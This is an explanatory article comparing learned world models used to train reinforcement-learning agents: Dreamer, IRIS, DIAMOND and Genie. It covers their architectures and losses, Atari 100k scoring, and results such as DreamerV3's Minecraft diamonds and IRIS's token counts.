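# World models as learned simulators for reinforcement learning: Dreamer, IRIS, DIAMOND and Genie compared

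## How a policy is trained inside a learned simulator

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and actions. Most world models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. This takes a lot of experience, which is slow to collect on a real robot or even in a video game. If the network's predictions are good enough, the program can do nearly all its practice inside the network and return to the real environment only occasionally.

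Dreamer, IRIS, DIAMOND and Genie all use learned simulators, but they differ in what the simulator outputs and in whether their developers intended to train a policy in it. Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019. IRIS (2022) came from the University of Geneva, and DIAMOND (2024) from Geneva, the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research. Genie is Google DeepMind's series of models that generate playable worlds.

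### Observations, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ, which in a video game is the image on the screen. It chooses an action aₜ, such as a joystick move, and receives a numerical reward rₜ, usually the change in score. The steps repeat until the episode ends, for instance when the player runs out of lives. The policy is the function that chooses the actions. Here it is always a neural network that gives each available action a probability, and training adjusts the network to make actions with better consequences more likely.

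"Better" has an exact meaning. The agent should maximise the expected discounted return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point scored 50 steps from now counts for about 0.61 of a point today. With γ = 0.95 it counts for about 0.08, and the agent has little reason to plan that far ahead.

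A single frame does not show everything the agent needs to know. A still image of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. This problem is called partial observability. The environment has a hidden state (in an old console game, the contents of the machine's memory), and the agent receives only an image that depends on it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) stacks four consecutive frames into one observation, which is enough to recover the ball's direction. Four frames are not enough in Kung Fu Master, where the screen looks the same each time the player has beaten a group of opponents and does not show who will come next.

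### What the world model predicts

A world model for reinforcement learning has to stand in for the whole environment, so it must return everything the environment returns. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models*, the paper that introduced IRIS, write the environment's behaviour as

p(xₜ₊₁, rₜ, dₜ | x₀, …, xₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

The world model is a network that approximates the probability distribution of the next observation, the reward and the episode end dₜ (1 if the episode is over and 0 otherwise), given all past observations and actions.

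The formula includes past observations because the environment is only partially observable. The model is action-conditioned so that different actions can lead to different futures; otherwise a policy could learn nothing from it. The predicted reward gives the policy something to maximise. The formula describes a distribution because several futures may fit the same past. Kaiser and colleagues point out that a model limited to a single prediction tends to produce a blurred overlay of the possibilities. Their model draws a random code first, so in Kung Fu Master it renders one plausible set of opponents sharply.

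Training a world model needs no human annotator as long as the actions and rewards are recorded along with the frames, because the recording contains the correct answers. For example, the network predicts frame 101 from the earlier frames and actions, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and the recorded frame.

*From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces how the term "world model", which first meant a simulator for control, came to include generators of 3D scenes and of video that users cannot control. A world model in this looser sense may be useless for training a policy because it takes no actions or predicts no reward.

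### The three-step loop

IRIS and DIAMOND alternate between the real environment and the model in the same way:

1. The current policy plays in the real environment for a while, and every observation, action, reward and episode end goes into a store.
2. The world model trains on all the data in the store.
3. The policy trains inside the updated world model, and the loop starts again with the improved policy.

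The policy learns in the third step, which starts from a real observation drawn from the store. The policy chooses an action, and the model returns a reward, an episode-end signal and a next observation. The policy then acts on that predicted observation, and the model predicts again from its own output. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or until the model predicts that the episode has ended. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses the resulting sequence, called an imagined rollout, to make actions that led to high predicted returns more likely. Since the rollout stops long before most games do, a second network, called the value network, estimates how much reward would have followed.

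IRIS and DIAMOND use real experience only to train the world model. The policy never learns directly from a real reward, so everything it learns about the game comes through the model, including the model's mistakes.

The agent returns to the real environment more than once during training, for two reasons. First, the policy starts out random, and a random player reaches only a small part of most games. A model trained only on random play of Breakout has seen almost no screens with most of the bricks gone. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) makes the general point that an agent can reach some parts of a difficult environment only after it has learned how to get there. Second, imagined data follow the current policy, and errors compound along the paths that this policy chooses, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes in passing.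 Each return to the real environment collects data on those paths.

### From a maze to Atari

Training a policy in a learned model predates deep learning. Richard Sutton proposed an architecture named Dyna around 1990 and tested it in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. After each real step, the program took k hypothetical steps in its learned model of the maze, and it applied the same learning rule to real and hypothetical steps. With k = 0 it learned by trial and error alone, while with k = 100 it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

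On the first trip through the maze, only the last move before the goal earns a reward, so the program learns only that move. Without a model, each further trip extends the known route by one square. With a model, the program can simulate moves it has already made and carry the value of the goal back along the route before the next trip, so it learns in fewer trips. Sutton's program could list every square in a table and always had its exact position, but neither is possible when the input is images.

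Ha and Schmidhuber extended this approach to images. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the shooting game VizDoom where the player must dodge fireballs. One network compressed each frame to 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then used evolutionary search to train a controller of only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model. In the real game, the controller survived about 1,100 steps on average; the task counts as solved at 750. It reached this score only after they added randomness to the model, because earlier controllers had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. In their other experiment, a car-racing game, the controller learned in the real game, and the model only supplied it with useful features. Both tasks were simple enough that one pass through the loop sufficed.

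SimPLe, the system of Kaiser and colleagues, ran the full loop on Atari games. Its world model is a video predictor that takes four frames and an action and outputs the next frame and the expected reward. The loop ran 15 times, with 6,400 real interactions in each round. An initial batch of random play added another 6,400, for a total of 102,400 interactions, or 114 minutes of game time. The policy took 15.2 million steps inside the model, about 148 for every real one. It also trained on the real data, but there was so little of it that Kaiser and colleagues call its effect negligible.

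SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow, a strong model-free method (one that learns from real experience without a world model), on almost all of the 26 games. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, each method did better on 13 games, as Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge in the later version of their paper. SimPLe's advantage over PPO, another model-free method, was gone by 500,000 interactions. The experiment showed that a policy can learn Atari games inside a video predictor, but not whether this works better than a carefully tuned model-free method.

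### Atari 100k and the human-normalised score

SimPLe's test conditions became a standard benchmark, Atari 100k, in which an agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games before it is evaluated. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 in papers that count frames, or a little under two hours of play at 60 frames a second. Atari agents without this limit usually train for 50 million actions, 500 times as many.

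The limit on interactions applies only to the real game. Imagined steps don't count toward it, but they take computing time. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, who introduced DIAMOND in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, report that a single run on a single game took about 2.9 days on one high-end consumer graphics card. Kaiser and colleagues kept only games on which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 interactions, so the benchmark leaves out games on which both methods failed to do so.

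Raw scores cannot be averaged across games, because a good result is about 20 in Pong and tens of thousands in Crazy Climber. The human-normalised score puts them on one scale:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. In Breakout, DIAMOND averages 132.5 points, random play 1.7 and the human 30.5. Its normalised score is

(132.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 130.8 / 28.8 ≈ 4.54

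so its margin over random play is about four and a half times the human's. In Private Eye, a game of long exploration, DIAMOND scores 114.3 against the human's 69,571.3, and the same formula gives about 0.001. One very good game can therefore hide many poor ones in an average. DIAMOND's mean over all 26 games is 1.46, above the human's 1, yet it beats the human in only 11 of them.

### Online and offline training

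The three-step loop is online training, because the agent can keep collecting real experience. In offline training, the world model learns from a fixed set of recordings produced by people or another policy. The policy then trains inside the world model and runs in the real environment for the first time in the final test.

The Dreamer family includes agents trained online and offline on the same task, finding diamonds in the game Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned online and from scratch, without human data. Every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million environment steps. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, took no steps in the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from offline experience.

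Offline training avoids the cost and risk of running a half-trained policy on the real system. But nothing corrects the model when the policy reaches situations the recordings don't cover, so the results depend heavily on which policy produced the recordings. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) built an offline version of Atari 100k with 100,000 steps per game, recorded from an expert policy because random play never reaches the later stages of games such as Hero or Frostbite. Policies trained entirely inside the resulting models reached a median score of 0.770, where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. This is good evidence that 100,000 well-chosen steps can support a usable simulator. It is little evidence of how much experience it takes to learn a game from nothing, because the expert itself needed hundreds of millions of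 real interactions.

An online model can also support a good policy while being accurate in fewer situations. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that use the loop, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, with one training run each. They froze each agent's final world model and trained a new policy in it from scratch. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, DIAMOND's original policy scored 19.7 and its new one scored −9.6. The new policies for the other four agents also scored much lower than the originals. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model in the loop only has to be accurate near the current policy's behavior, because new data keep updating it as the policy changes.

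To test whether continual updating explains the gap, they froze the world models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, a third agent declined less, a fourth did not decline, and the fifth showed no clear pattern. Continual updating therefore explains only part of the gap. A high score from online training is good evidence about the agent but rather weak evidence that its world model would work as a simulator on its own.

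### What "pixel-space" covers

All four systems learn from images, but strictly only a model that predicts the image itself is a pixel-space world model. DIAMOND does this, and its policy takes the generated image as input, just as it would take a frame of the real game. IRIS predicts tokens, which are codes from a finite learned set, and a decoder turns them into an image for the policy. Dreamer predicts a latent state, a compact learned code that represents the observation and its history, and its policy takes that code as input without needing an image.

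A world model can predict either a compressed representation of each frame or the full image. Alonso and colleagues argue that compression may discard small details that should change the agent's behaviour, such as a distant traffic light. Predicting full images preserves more of these details but takes more computation.

Genie generates video that a person can steer. The worlds described in *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) start from a text prompt, run at 24 frames per second and stay consistent for a few minutes. Dreamer, IRIS and DIAMOND were built to train policies, and each includes a reward predictor and a learning algorithm, whereas Genie was built for generating and exploring worlds. Google DeepMind (2024) presented agent training as a prospect when it announced Genie 2, writing that the model "could enable future agents to be trained". The latest version, announced in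 *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) on October 27, 2026, adds sound, better physics and live steering through Google's Gemini models.

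## Dreamer: predicting compact states instead of frames

The first Dreamer takes in colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, each made up of 12,288 numbers, few of which matter for the agent's next action. Its world model compresses each image into a latent state and predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. The network that does this, the recurrent state-space model, first appeared in PlaNet, a 2018 agent by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that used it to search for good actions at every step. The first three versions of Dreamer kept the network but replaced the search with a trained policy.

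### One step of the model

The state has two parts. The first, hₜ, is a memory. A recurrent network, meaning one that takes its own previous output as an input, updates it at every step. It is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same hₜ. The second part, zₜ, is a code for the current frame, which the model samples from a probability distribution. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, write DreamerV3's model as six components:

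- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continuation predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model samples from the distribution on the right, and cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

In one training step on a recorded game of Pong, the sequence model combines the previous memory, the previous code and the recorded action into hₜ. The dynamics predictor uses hₜ alone to output the prior, a distribution over codes for the current frame. The encoder uses hₜ and the actual frame to output the posterior, another distribution over codes, from which the model samples zₜ. The remaining components use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward, whether the game continues, and the frame itself. Because hₜ carries information from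 earlier frames, it can encode the ball's direction, so DreamerV2 does not use the stack of four frames that SimPLe needed.

An imagined rollout has no frame to encode, so the model samples the code from the prior. The policy then picks an action, and the sequence model computes the next memory from the code and the action. The policy therefore learns something useful only if the prior's codes resemble the ones the encoder would have produced. Sampling also lets the model represent chance, much as SimPLe's random code did, because the prior can spread its probability over several codes and each rollout draws one of them.

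### What each part of the loss prevents

DreamerV3 trains all six components together. For each step of a recorded sequence it adds up

prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

with

prediction loss = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

where q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p is the prior.

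The prediction loss measures errors in the predicted frame, reward and continuation signal. The frame term keeps information in the state. Without it, little would stop the encoder from giving every frame the same code, which the prior could predict perfectly but which would carry no information about the frame. The reward term trains the model to predict the rewards that the policy maximises in imagination. The continuation term trains it to predict when an episode ends, so that the policy is not credited with imagined rewards after that point.

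The other two losses bring the prior and the encoder together. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions agree and grows as the second gives less probability to what the first produces. The stop-gradient mark, sg, means that training treats that distribution as fixed. The dynamics loss holds the encoder's distribution fixed and moves the prior toward it. Without this loss, a model could describe recorded frames well and still produce nonsense in a rollout, where only the prior is available. The representation loss moves the encoder toward the prior, which discourages codes with detail that the prior cannot predict.

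The representation loss has the smaller weight because the prior is poor early in training, and pulling the codes strongly toward it would damage them. This unequal weighting, called KL balancing, dates from DreamerV2. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) compared it with equal weighting on 55 Atari games, and KL balancing did better on 44 and worse on six.

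The max(1, ·) guards against codes that are easy to predict because they contain no information. When the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both losses are constant and have no gradient, so training concentrates on the prediction loss. If the encoder is certain of its code, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the prior's probability for that code, so it falls below 1 nat when that probability exceeds about 0.37.

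### Three versions

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer. Its code zₜ was a list of 30 numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. On 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, Dreamer averaged 823 out of a possible 1,000 points per episode after 5 million steps. D4PG, a strong model-free agent, needed 100 million steps to reach 786. PlaNet averaged 332 with the same kind of world model, so most of Dreamer's gain over it came from how Dreamer chose actions.

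DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible values. The code holds at most 160 bits (32 variables of 5 bits each), while a greyscale frame of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 32,768 bits. The discrete codes gave better results than Gaussian ones on 42 of the 55 games and worse results on eight. Hafner and colleagues write that they do not know why, but one of their hypotheses is that a Gaussian has a single peak, so it fits poorly when the next frame could be one of several quite different things, as when the player enters a new room. DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level scores on this benchmark by learning entirely inside a separately trained world model.

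DreamerV3 learns more than 150 tasks in eight domains, from Atari and simulated robots to Minecraft, without retuning its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in April 2025. Using the same settings everywhere is difficult because reward sizes differ enormously between tasks. DreamerV3's reward predictor therefore outputs probabilities over a fixed set of values whose spacing grows exponentially, so a reward of 1,000 does not cause a much larger training update than a reward of 1. For inputs that are lists of numbers instead of images, DreamerV3 applies symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and leaves numbers near 0 almost unchanged.

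DreamerV2 had also needed different weights on its KL term, 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control. Detailed 3D scenes need strong pressure to discard irrelevant detail, but in games with simple graphics a single pixel may decide the outcome. According to Hafner and colleagues, combining the 1-nat threshold with the small representation weight removed the need to choose a different KL weight for each domain.

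The "one set of hyperparameters" does not include the replay ratio, which still varies with the task. This ratio is the number of recorded steps the agent trains on for every new real step. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* lists values from 32 for Minecraft to 1,024 for BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. The preprint's control-suite runs also used a model of 12 million parameters instead of the usual 200 million. A new user still has to decide how much computation to use, but this is easier than tuning a loss function. In tests on two domains, larger models and higher replay ratios both raised scores and reduced the real experience the agent needed.

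### The policy never receives a frame

DreamerV3's policy and value networks take only hₜ and zₜ as input. The decoder does not run during imagination. In the real game, the encoder turns each frame into a state, and the policy acts on it without searching over possible futures.

Imagining experience this way takes little compute. DreamerV2 could simulate 2,500 rollouts, each 15 steps long, in parallel on one graphics card. Over 200 million frames of an Atari game, it learned from 468 billion imagined states in under ten days, or roughly 10,000 for every real input. SimPLe, which generated every frame, had a ratio of about 148 to one.

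The decoder's errors shape the state during training, and afterwards the decoder can still turn imagined states into video for people. In one demonstration, DreamerV3's model received five frames from unfamiliar recordings of a maze and a four-legged robot, plus the full list of actions, and predicted the next 45 frames of each. Such videos are only indirect evidence about what the policy learns from, because the decoder may blur an object that the state does represent.

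### Diamonds in Minecraft

To collect a diamond in Minecraft, a player in a randomly generated 3D world must gather wood, craft tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents from scratch, without human recordings, for 100 million steps each, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Each agent received a 64 by 64 image, its inventory and its health, and chose among 25 actions. Episodes lasted at most 30 minutes of game time. In each episode, an agent earned 1 point the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, plus or minus 0.01 for each heart of health gained or lost.

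They also made the game easier, which matters for judging the result. Crafting an item took a single action, and blocks broke within a few steps, while the normal game requires holding a button, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy choosing among 25 actions would do that by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting problem. The competing agents had the same advantage.

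All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond, and none of the competing agents did. DreamerV3's average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, which are all model-free. Each milestone is worth one point, so DreamerV3 reached about nine of the 12 in a typical episode. Each run took about nine days on one graphics card. VPT, an earlier OpenAI system that also obtained diamonds, used recordings of human players and 720 graphics cards for nine days, but its task was harder because blocks broke more slowly and it had to craft with the mouse.

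At the end of training, however, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The experiment is strong evidence that learning in imagination can find a distant goal with sparse rewards, but the resulting agent could not obtain diamonds reliably.

### Which signals shape the state

The model could learn what to represent in its state from the frames or from its errors in predicting the task's rewards and values. Hafner and colleagues tested these two influences separately on 14 tasks. In one variant of DreamerV3, the reward and value predictors trained as usual, but their errors no longer changed the encoder and the memory. In the other variant, the decoder trained as usual, but its errors no longer changed them.

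Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, and the reward and value signals helped further on some tasks. The paper shows this in learning curves without a table of scores, but a similar experiment on DreamerV2 gives an idea of the size of the effect. It covers 55 Atari games and scores each against the human world record, with a cap at 1. The full agent averaged 0.25, compared with 0.24 without the reward signal and 0.01 without the image signal. Blocking the image signal made results worse on 51 games and better on three, while blocking the reward signal made them worse on 22 and better on 15.

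This makes sense because a reward is a single number, and in many games it is zero at most steps, while every frame provides thousands of values to predict. Hafner and colleagues also suggest that a state may carry over better to new situations if it does not depend on past rewards.

### Irrelevant pixels and tiny objects

Reconstruction error is summed over all the pixels, so a large background counts for much more than a small object that decides the game. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2-Dreamer* that the model therefore spends its capacity on scenery and may leave out what the policy needs. DreamerV2 had already run into a similar problem in Video Pinball, the only game where it fell clearly behind the model-free agents. Its developers suspected that the cause was the ball, which covers only one of the 4,096 pixels.

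Dreamer can do well in games that depend on a tiny object. DreamerV3 scored 940,631 in Video Pinball after 200 million frames, ahead of PPO and MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and never reconstructs images. But with the much smaller amount of data allowed by Atari 100k, the preprint's DreamerV3 averaged 10 points in Breakout, which also depends on a small ball, while IRIS averaged 84. IRIS compresses frames too, so compression alone cannot explain the gap.

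The ablation refutes the idea that the model would do better by ignoring the pixels and learning only from rewards. But the ablated agents had no substitute for reconstruction, so the ablation cannot show that reconstruction is the best way to learn from images. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues tested a substitute, a contrastive objective that trains the state to match its own frame better than other frames. It solved about half of the control tasks, and reconstruction did better on most of the tasks.

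Newer substitutes for the decoder do better. Morihira and colleagues removed DreamerV3's decoder and instead compared two vectors, one computed from the frame by the encoder and the other from the latent state by a simple projection. Their loss is lower when corresponding entries of the two vectors rise and fall together across the training data, and higher when different entries are correlated. The state then has to carry information about the frame, and its entries cannot all carry the same information. The method performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It performed far better on five tasks with shrunken objects, including a pole at one-twentieth of its normal width. Training for a million steps took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 with the decoder.

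*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) tested Dreamer without pixel reconstruction on Crafter, a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements. DreamerV3 scored 14.5%. Removing reconstruction without a replacement cut the score to 3.2%, in line with the ablation. Predicting the encoder's output for the next frame, instead of its pixels, raised it to 16.2%, although the difference from DreamerV3 was within the noise and the total reward was lower (9.8 against 11.7). The choice of substitute matters, since *MuDreamer* (2024), which trains the model to predict actions and values, scored only 7.3% on Crafter, though Hauri and Zenke note that it had matched Dreamer on Atari and control tasks. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), predicting the next frame's embedding also improved results on 3D memory and navigation tasks and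 matched strong agents on the control suite.

Backgrounds that move on their own are harder to handle, and Morihira and colleagues have not yet tested their method on them. Scenes often mix motion the agent controls with motion it does not, such as other cars on the road. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) split the latent state into a branch that depends on the action and a branch that largely does not. To keep the branches separate, they also have the model predict the agent's action from two successive states of the first branch. Their agent outperformed earlier ones in a driving simulator and on control tasks with video playing in the background. The uncontrolled motion was useful in the driving task because the policy could take the predicted movement of other cars as an input.

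### When this design is a good choice

Dreamer suits tasks where the agent can collect its own experience and observe rewards, real steps are hard to collect, and only about one graphics card is available for training. It is also a sensible first choice for an unfamiliar task because its settings need little adjustment. If the object the task depends on covers only a few pixels, results from Morihira and colleagues suggest that a version without a decoder would work better.

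Dreamer's design is less suitable for people who want the simulator itself. A policy trained on Dreamer's states works only with the encoder that produces them, so it cannot move to another world model. A policy that takes camera images cannot train in latent rollouts unless the decoder generates every frame, which removes most of the reduction in computation. Accuracy may be another obstacle. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, which introduced Dreamer 4, reports that earlier world models predicted object interactions poorly in complex environments, and Dreamer 4 uses a new architecture to address this. Someone who wants to train an image-based policy, or check frame by frame what it experienced, needs a model that generates the frames.

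## IRIS: predicting frames as sequences of tokens

IRIS generates frames much as a language model generates text. Its world model combines an autoencoder with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models such as GPT. The autoencoder's encoder compresses each frame into a short sequence of tokens from a learned vocabulary. The transformer predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into an image for the policy.

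IRIS represents each frame of 64 by 64 pixels with 16 tokens, instead of the 4,096 it would need with one token per pixel. The shorter sequence greatly reduces the transformer's computation, which grows with the square of the sequence length because each position is related to the earlier ones.

### Turning a frame into tokens

The encoder outputs 16 vectors for each frame, one for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. The model also keeps a table of 512 learned vectors, e₁ to e₅₁₂, which is its vocabulary. For each encoder output yᵏ, it finds the closest vector in the table and keeps only that vector's number:

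zᵏ = argminᵢ ‖yᵏ − eᵢ‖

The frame is now 16 whole numbers between 1 and 512. Each takes 9 bits, so the frame takes 144 bits, against 98,304 for the original colour image. That is close to the 160-bit limit of DreamerV2's code, but Dreamer's decoder also receives the memory hₜ. IRIS encodes every frame independently, so the 16 tokens must contain everything the decoder needs.

The autoencoder trains on recorded frames with four equally weighted terms:

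‖x − D(z)‖₁ + ‖sg(E(x)) − e(z)‖² + ‖sg(e(z)) − E(x)‖² + perceptual loss

Here E(x) is the encoder's output, e(z) the table vectors chosen for it, D(z) the restored image and sg the stop-gradient operator from Dreamer's loss. The first term adds up the pixel errors. The second moves the chosen table vectors toward the encoder's outputs, and the third moves the outputs toward the chosen vectors. The perceptual loss compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and restored images.

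The lookup makes training difficult because a tiny change in yᵏ usually leaves the choice of token unchanged, so no gradient passes through it. IRIS therefore copies the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder, as though the lookup had left yᵏ unchanged.

IRIS trains its autoencoder separately from the transformer and has no counterpart to Dreamer's representation loss, so the transformer has to predict whatever tokens the autoencoder produces. Micheli and colleagues also pass every frame of the real game through the autoencoder before the policy sees it, so that the policy gets the same kind of image in the real game as in the world model. If the autoencoder erases an object, the policy never sees it.

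### Predicting the next frame

The transformer reads frames and actions as one sequence:

z₀¹ … z₀¹⁶ a₀ z₁¹ … z₁¹⁶ a₁ …

From this it predicts three distributions:

- Next frame: ẑᵏₜ₊₁ ~ p(ẑᵏₜ₊₁ | z₀, …, zₜ, a₀, …, aₜ, ẑ¹ₜ₊₁, …, ẑᵏ⁻¹ₜ₊₁), for k = 1 to 16
- Reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | z₀, …, zₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)
- Episode end: d̂ₜ ~ p(d̂ₜ | z₀, …, zₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

Each token's prediction also depends on the tokens already chosen for the same frame. The loss for the tokens and the episode end is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A recorded token has a loss of 0.69 if the transformer gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it gave it 0.99. For the reward, IRIS uses either cross-entropy or squared error, depending on the game's rewards.

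Each time step takes up 17 tokens, 16 for the frame and one for the action. The transformer trains on segments of 20 steps, so its input is 20 × 17 = 340 tokens long. Twenty steps cover 80 Atari frames, or about 1.3 seconds of play, and the transformer has no access to anything earlier.

In training, the transformer can process a whole segment in one pass because the recording already contains every token. In imagination, it has to generate the tokens one at a time. The first pass gives the probabilities for token 1, and IRIS samples the token from them. The second pass takes that token as an extra input and gives the probabilities for token 2, and so on for 16 passes per frame. An imagined rollout of 20 steps therefore needs 320 sequential passes, whereas Dreamer samples its whole code for a frame at once.

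### Several possible futures, or only one

Suppose an opponent is about to enter from the left or the right with equal probability, and a separate token describes each edge of the screen. A model that samples the two tokens independently will show an opponent on both sides a quarter of the time and no opponent another quarter of the time. IRIS samples the left token first, so if that token shows an opponent, the model can make an opponent on the right very unlikely.

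Drawing tokens in sequence therefore lets the model represent any joint distribution over the 16 tokens. Dreamer predicts the 32 variables of its code independently of one another, given the memory. In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2024) consider this a possible limitation, although they note that Dreamer can reduce the problem by encouraging codes whose parts are independent.

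The benefit is visible in Kung Fu Master, where Micheli and colleagues started the IRIS world model four times from the same frame, which contained only the player. The model generated different types and numbers of opponents each time. It also reproduced the game's rule that an opponent disappears after the player hits it.

The same method copies Pong almost exactly because the game is nearly deterministic. When the next frame is certain, the transformer can put nearly all the probability on one token at each position, so sampling makes little difference. After 120 games of training, the model received the recorded actions and first two frames of a Pong game it had not seen, enough to show which way the ball was moving. It reproduced the ball's path, both paddles and the change on the scoreboard after a point. This is one selected sequence, and it does not show that the model would be reliable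 under another policy. Lu and colleagues trained a new Pong policy from scratch in Simulus, a later token-based model, and the policy scored only −11.6, against 20.8 for the original agent.

The model also learned to predict rewards and episode ends. In imagined games of Breakout, it predicted a reward when the ball broke a brick, left the brick out of later frames, and ended the episode when the player missed the ball.

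### More tokens per frame

Sixteen tokens are too few for some games. In Alien, a maze game with many small sprites, the autoencoder often erased the player, changed colours and put rewards in the wrong place. With 64 tokens it restored the frames properly. Micheli and colleagues then trained the whole agent with 64 tokens on three visually detailed games:

| Game | Random play | IRIS, 16 tokens | IRIS, 64 tokens | Human |
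|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 420.0 | 570.0 | 7,127.7 |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 853.6 | 1,890.4 | 8,503.3 |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 53.1 | 282.5 | 753.1 |

The score rose by 36% in Alien, 121% in Asterix and 432% in Bank Heist, though it stayed far below the human score in all three. Micheli and colleagues take the small gain in Alien as a sign that the game is hard to learn even with a good simulator. The results show that the autoencoder limited the agent's performance in some of these games, but three games are too few to show how often this happens across Atari.

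With 64 tokens per frame, each step takes 65 positions, so a 20-step segment grows from 340 to 1,300 tokens. The transformer has to relate about 15 times as many pairs of positions, and each generated frame needs 64 passes instead of 16. The measured slowdown on Crafter was smaller, from 6 environment frames per second to 2, because training includes other work too. After a million frames, the average return was 4.4 with 16 tokens and 5.5 with 64.

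Even with 16 tokens per frame, IRIS took about 3.5 days per Atari game on a data-centre graphics card. According to Kim, spreading a frame over several tokens captures visual detail but makes the world model slow to run. Later designs try to avoid this trade-off by using fewer tokens, predicting all of a frame's tokens at once, or, as *DreamFormer* (2026) describes, compressing the whole observation into a single token.

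### Fewer tokens

Consecutive frames are mostly alike, so encoding each one independently wastes tokens. Δ-IRIS (Micheli et al., 2024) also gives the encoder and decoder the previous frame and action, so the tokens need to record only what the decoder cannot predict from them. If the player presses "right", the decoder can predict the player's new position, but a cow that appears at random has to be encoded in the tokens. With four tokens per frame from a vocabulary of 1,024, Δ-IRIS reconstructed held-out Crafter frames with about a ninth of the error of IRIS's autoencoder, which used 64 tokens.

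To check what these tokens contain, Micheli and colleagues replaced them with random ones and let the model continue. The model still generated the map, the agent's movements and the agent's wood supply correctly, but cows appeared and vanished for no reason. This is good evidence that the decoder had learned the predictable rules, while the transformer modelled the chance events.

Tokens that record only changes make prediction harder for the transformer, since it would have to add up all the past changes to determine where everything is. Δ-IRIS therefore inserts a continuous summary of each frame into the transformer's input. Without these summaries, the average return after 10 million Crafter frames was 12.6 instead of 16.1.

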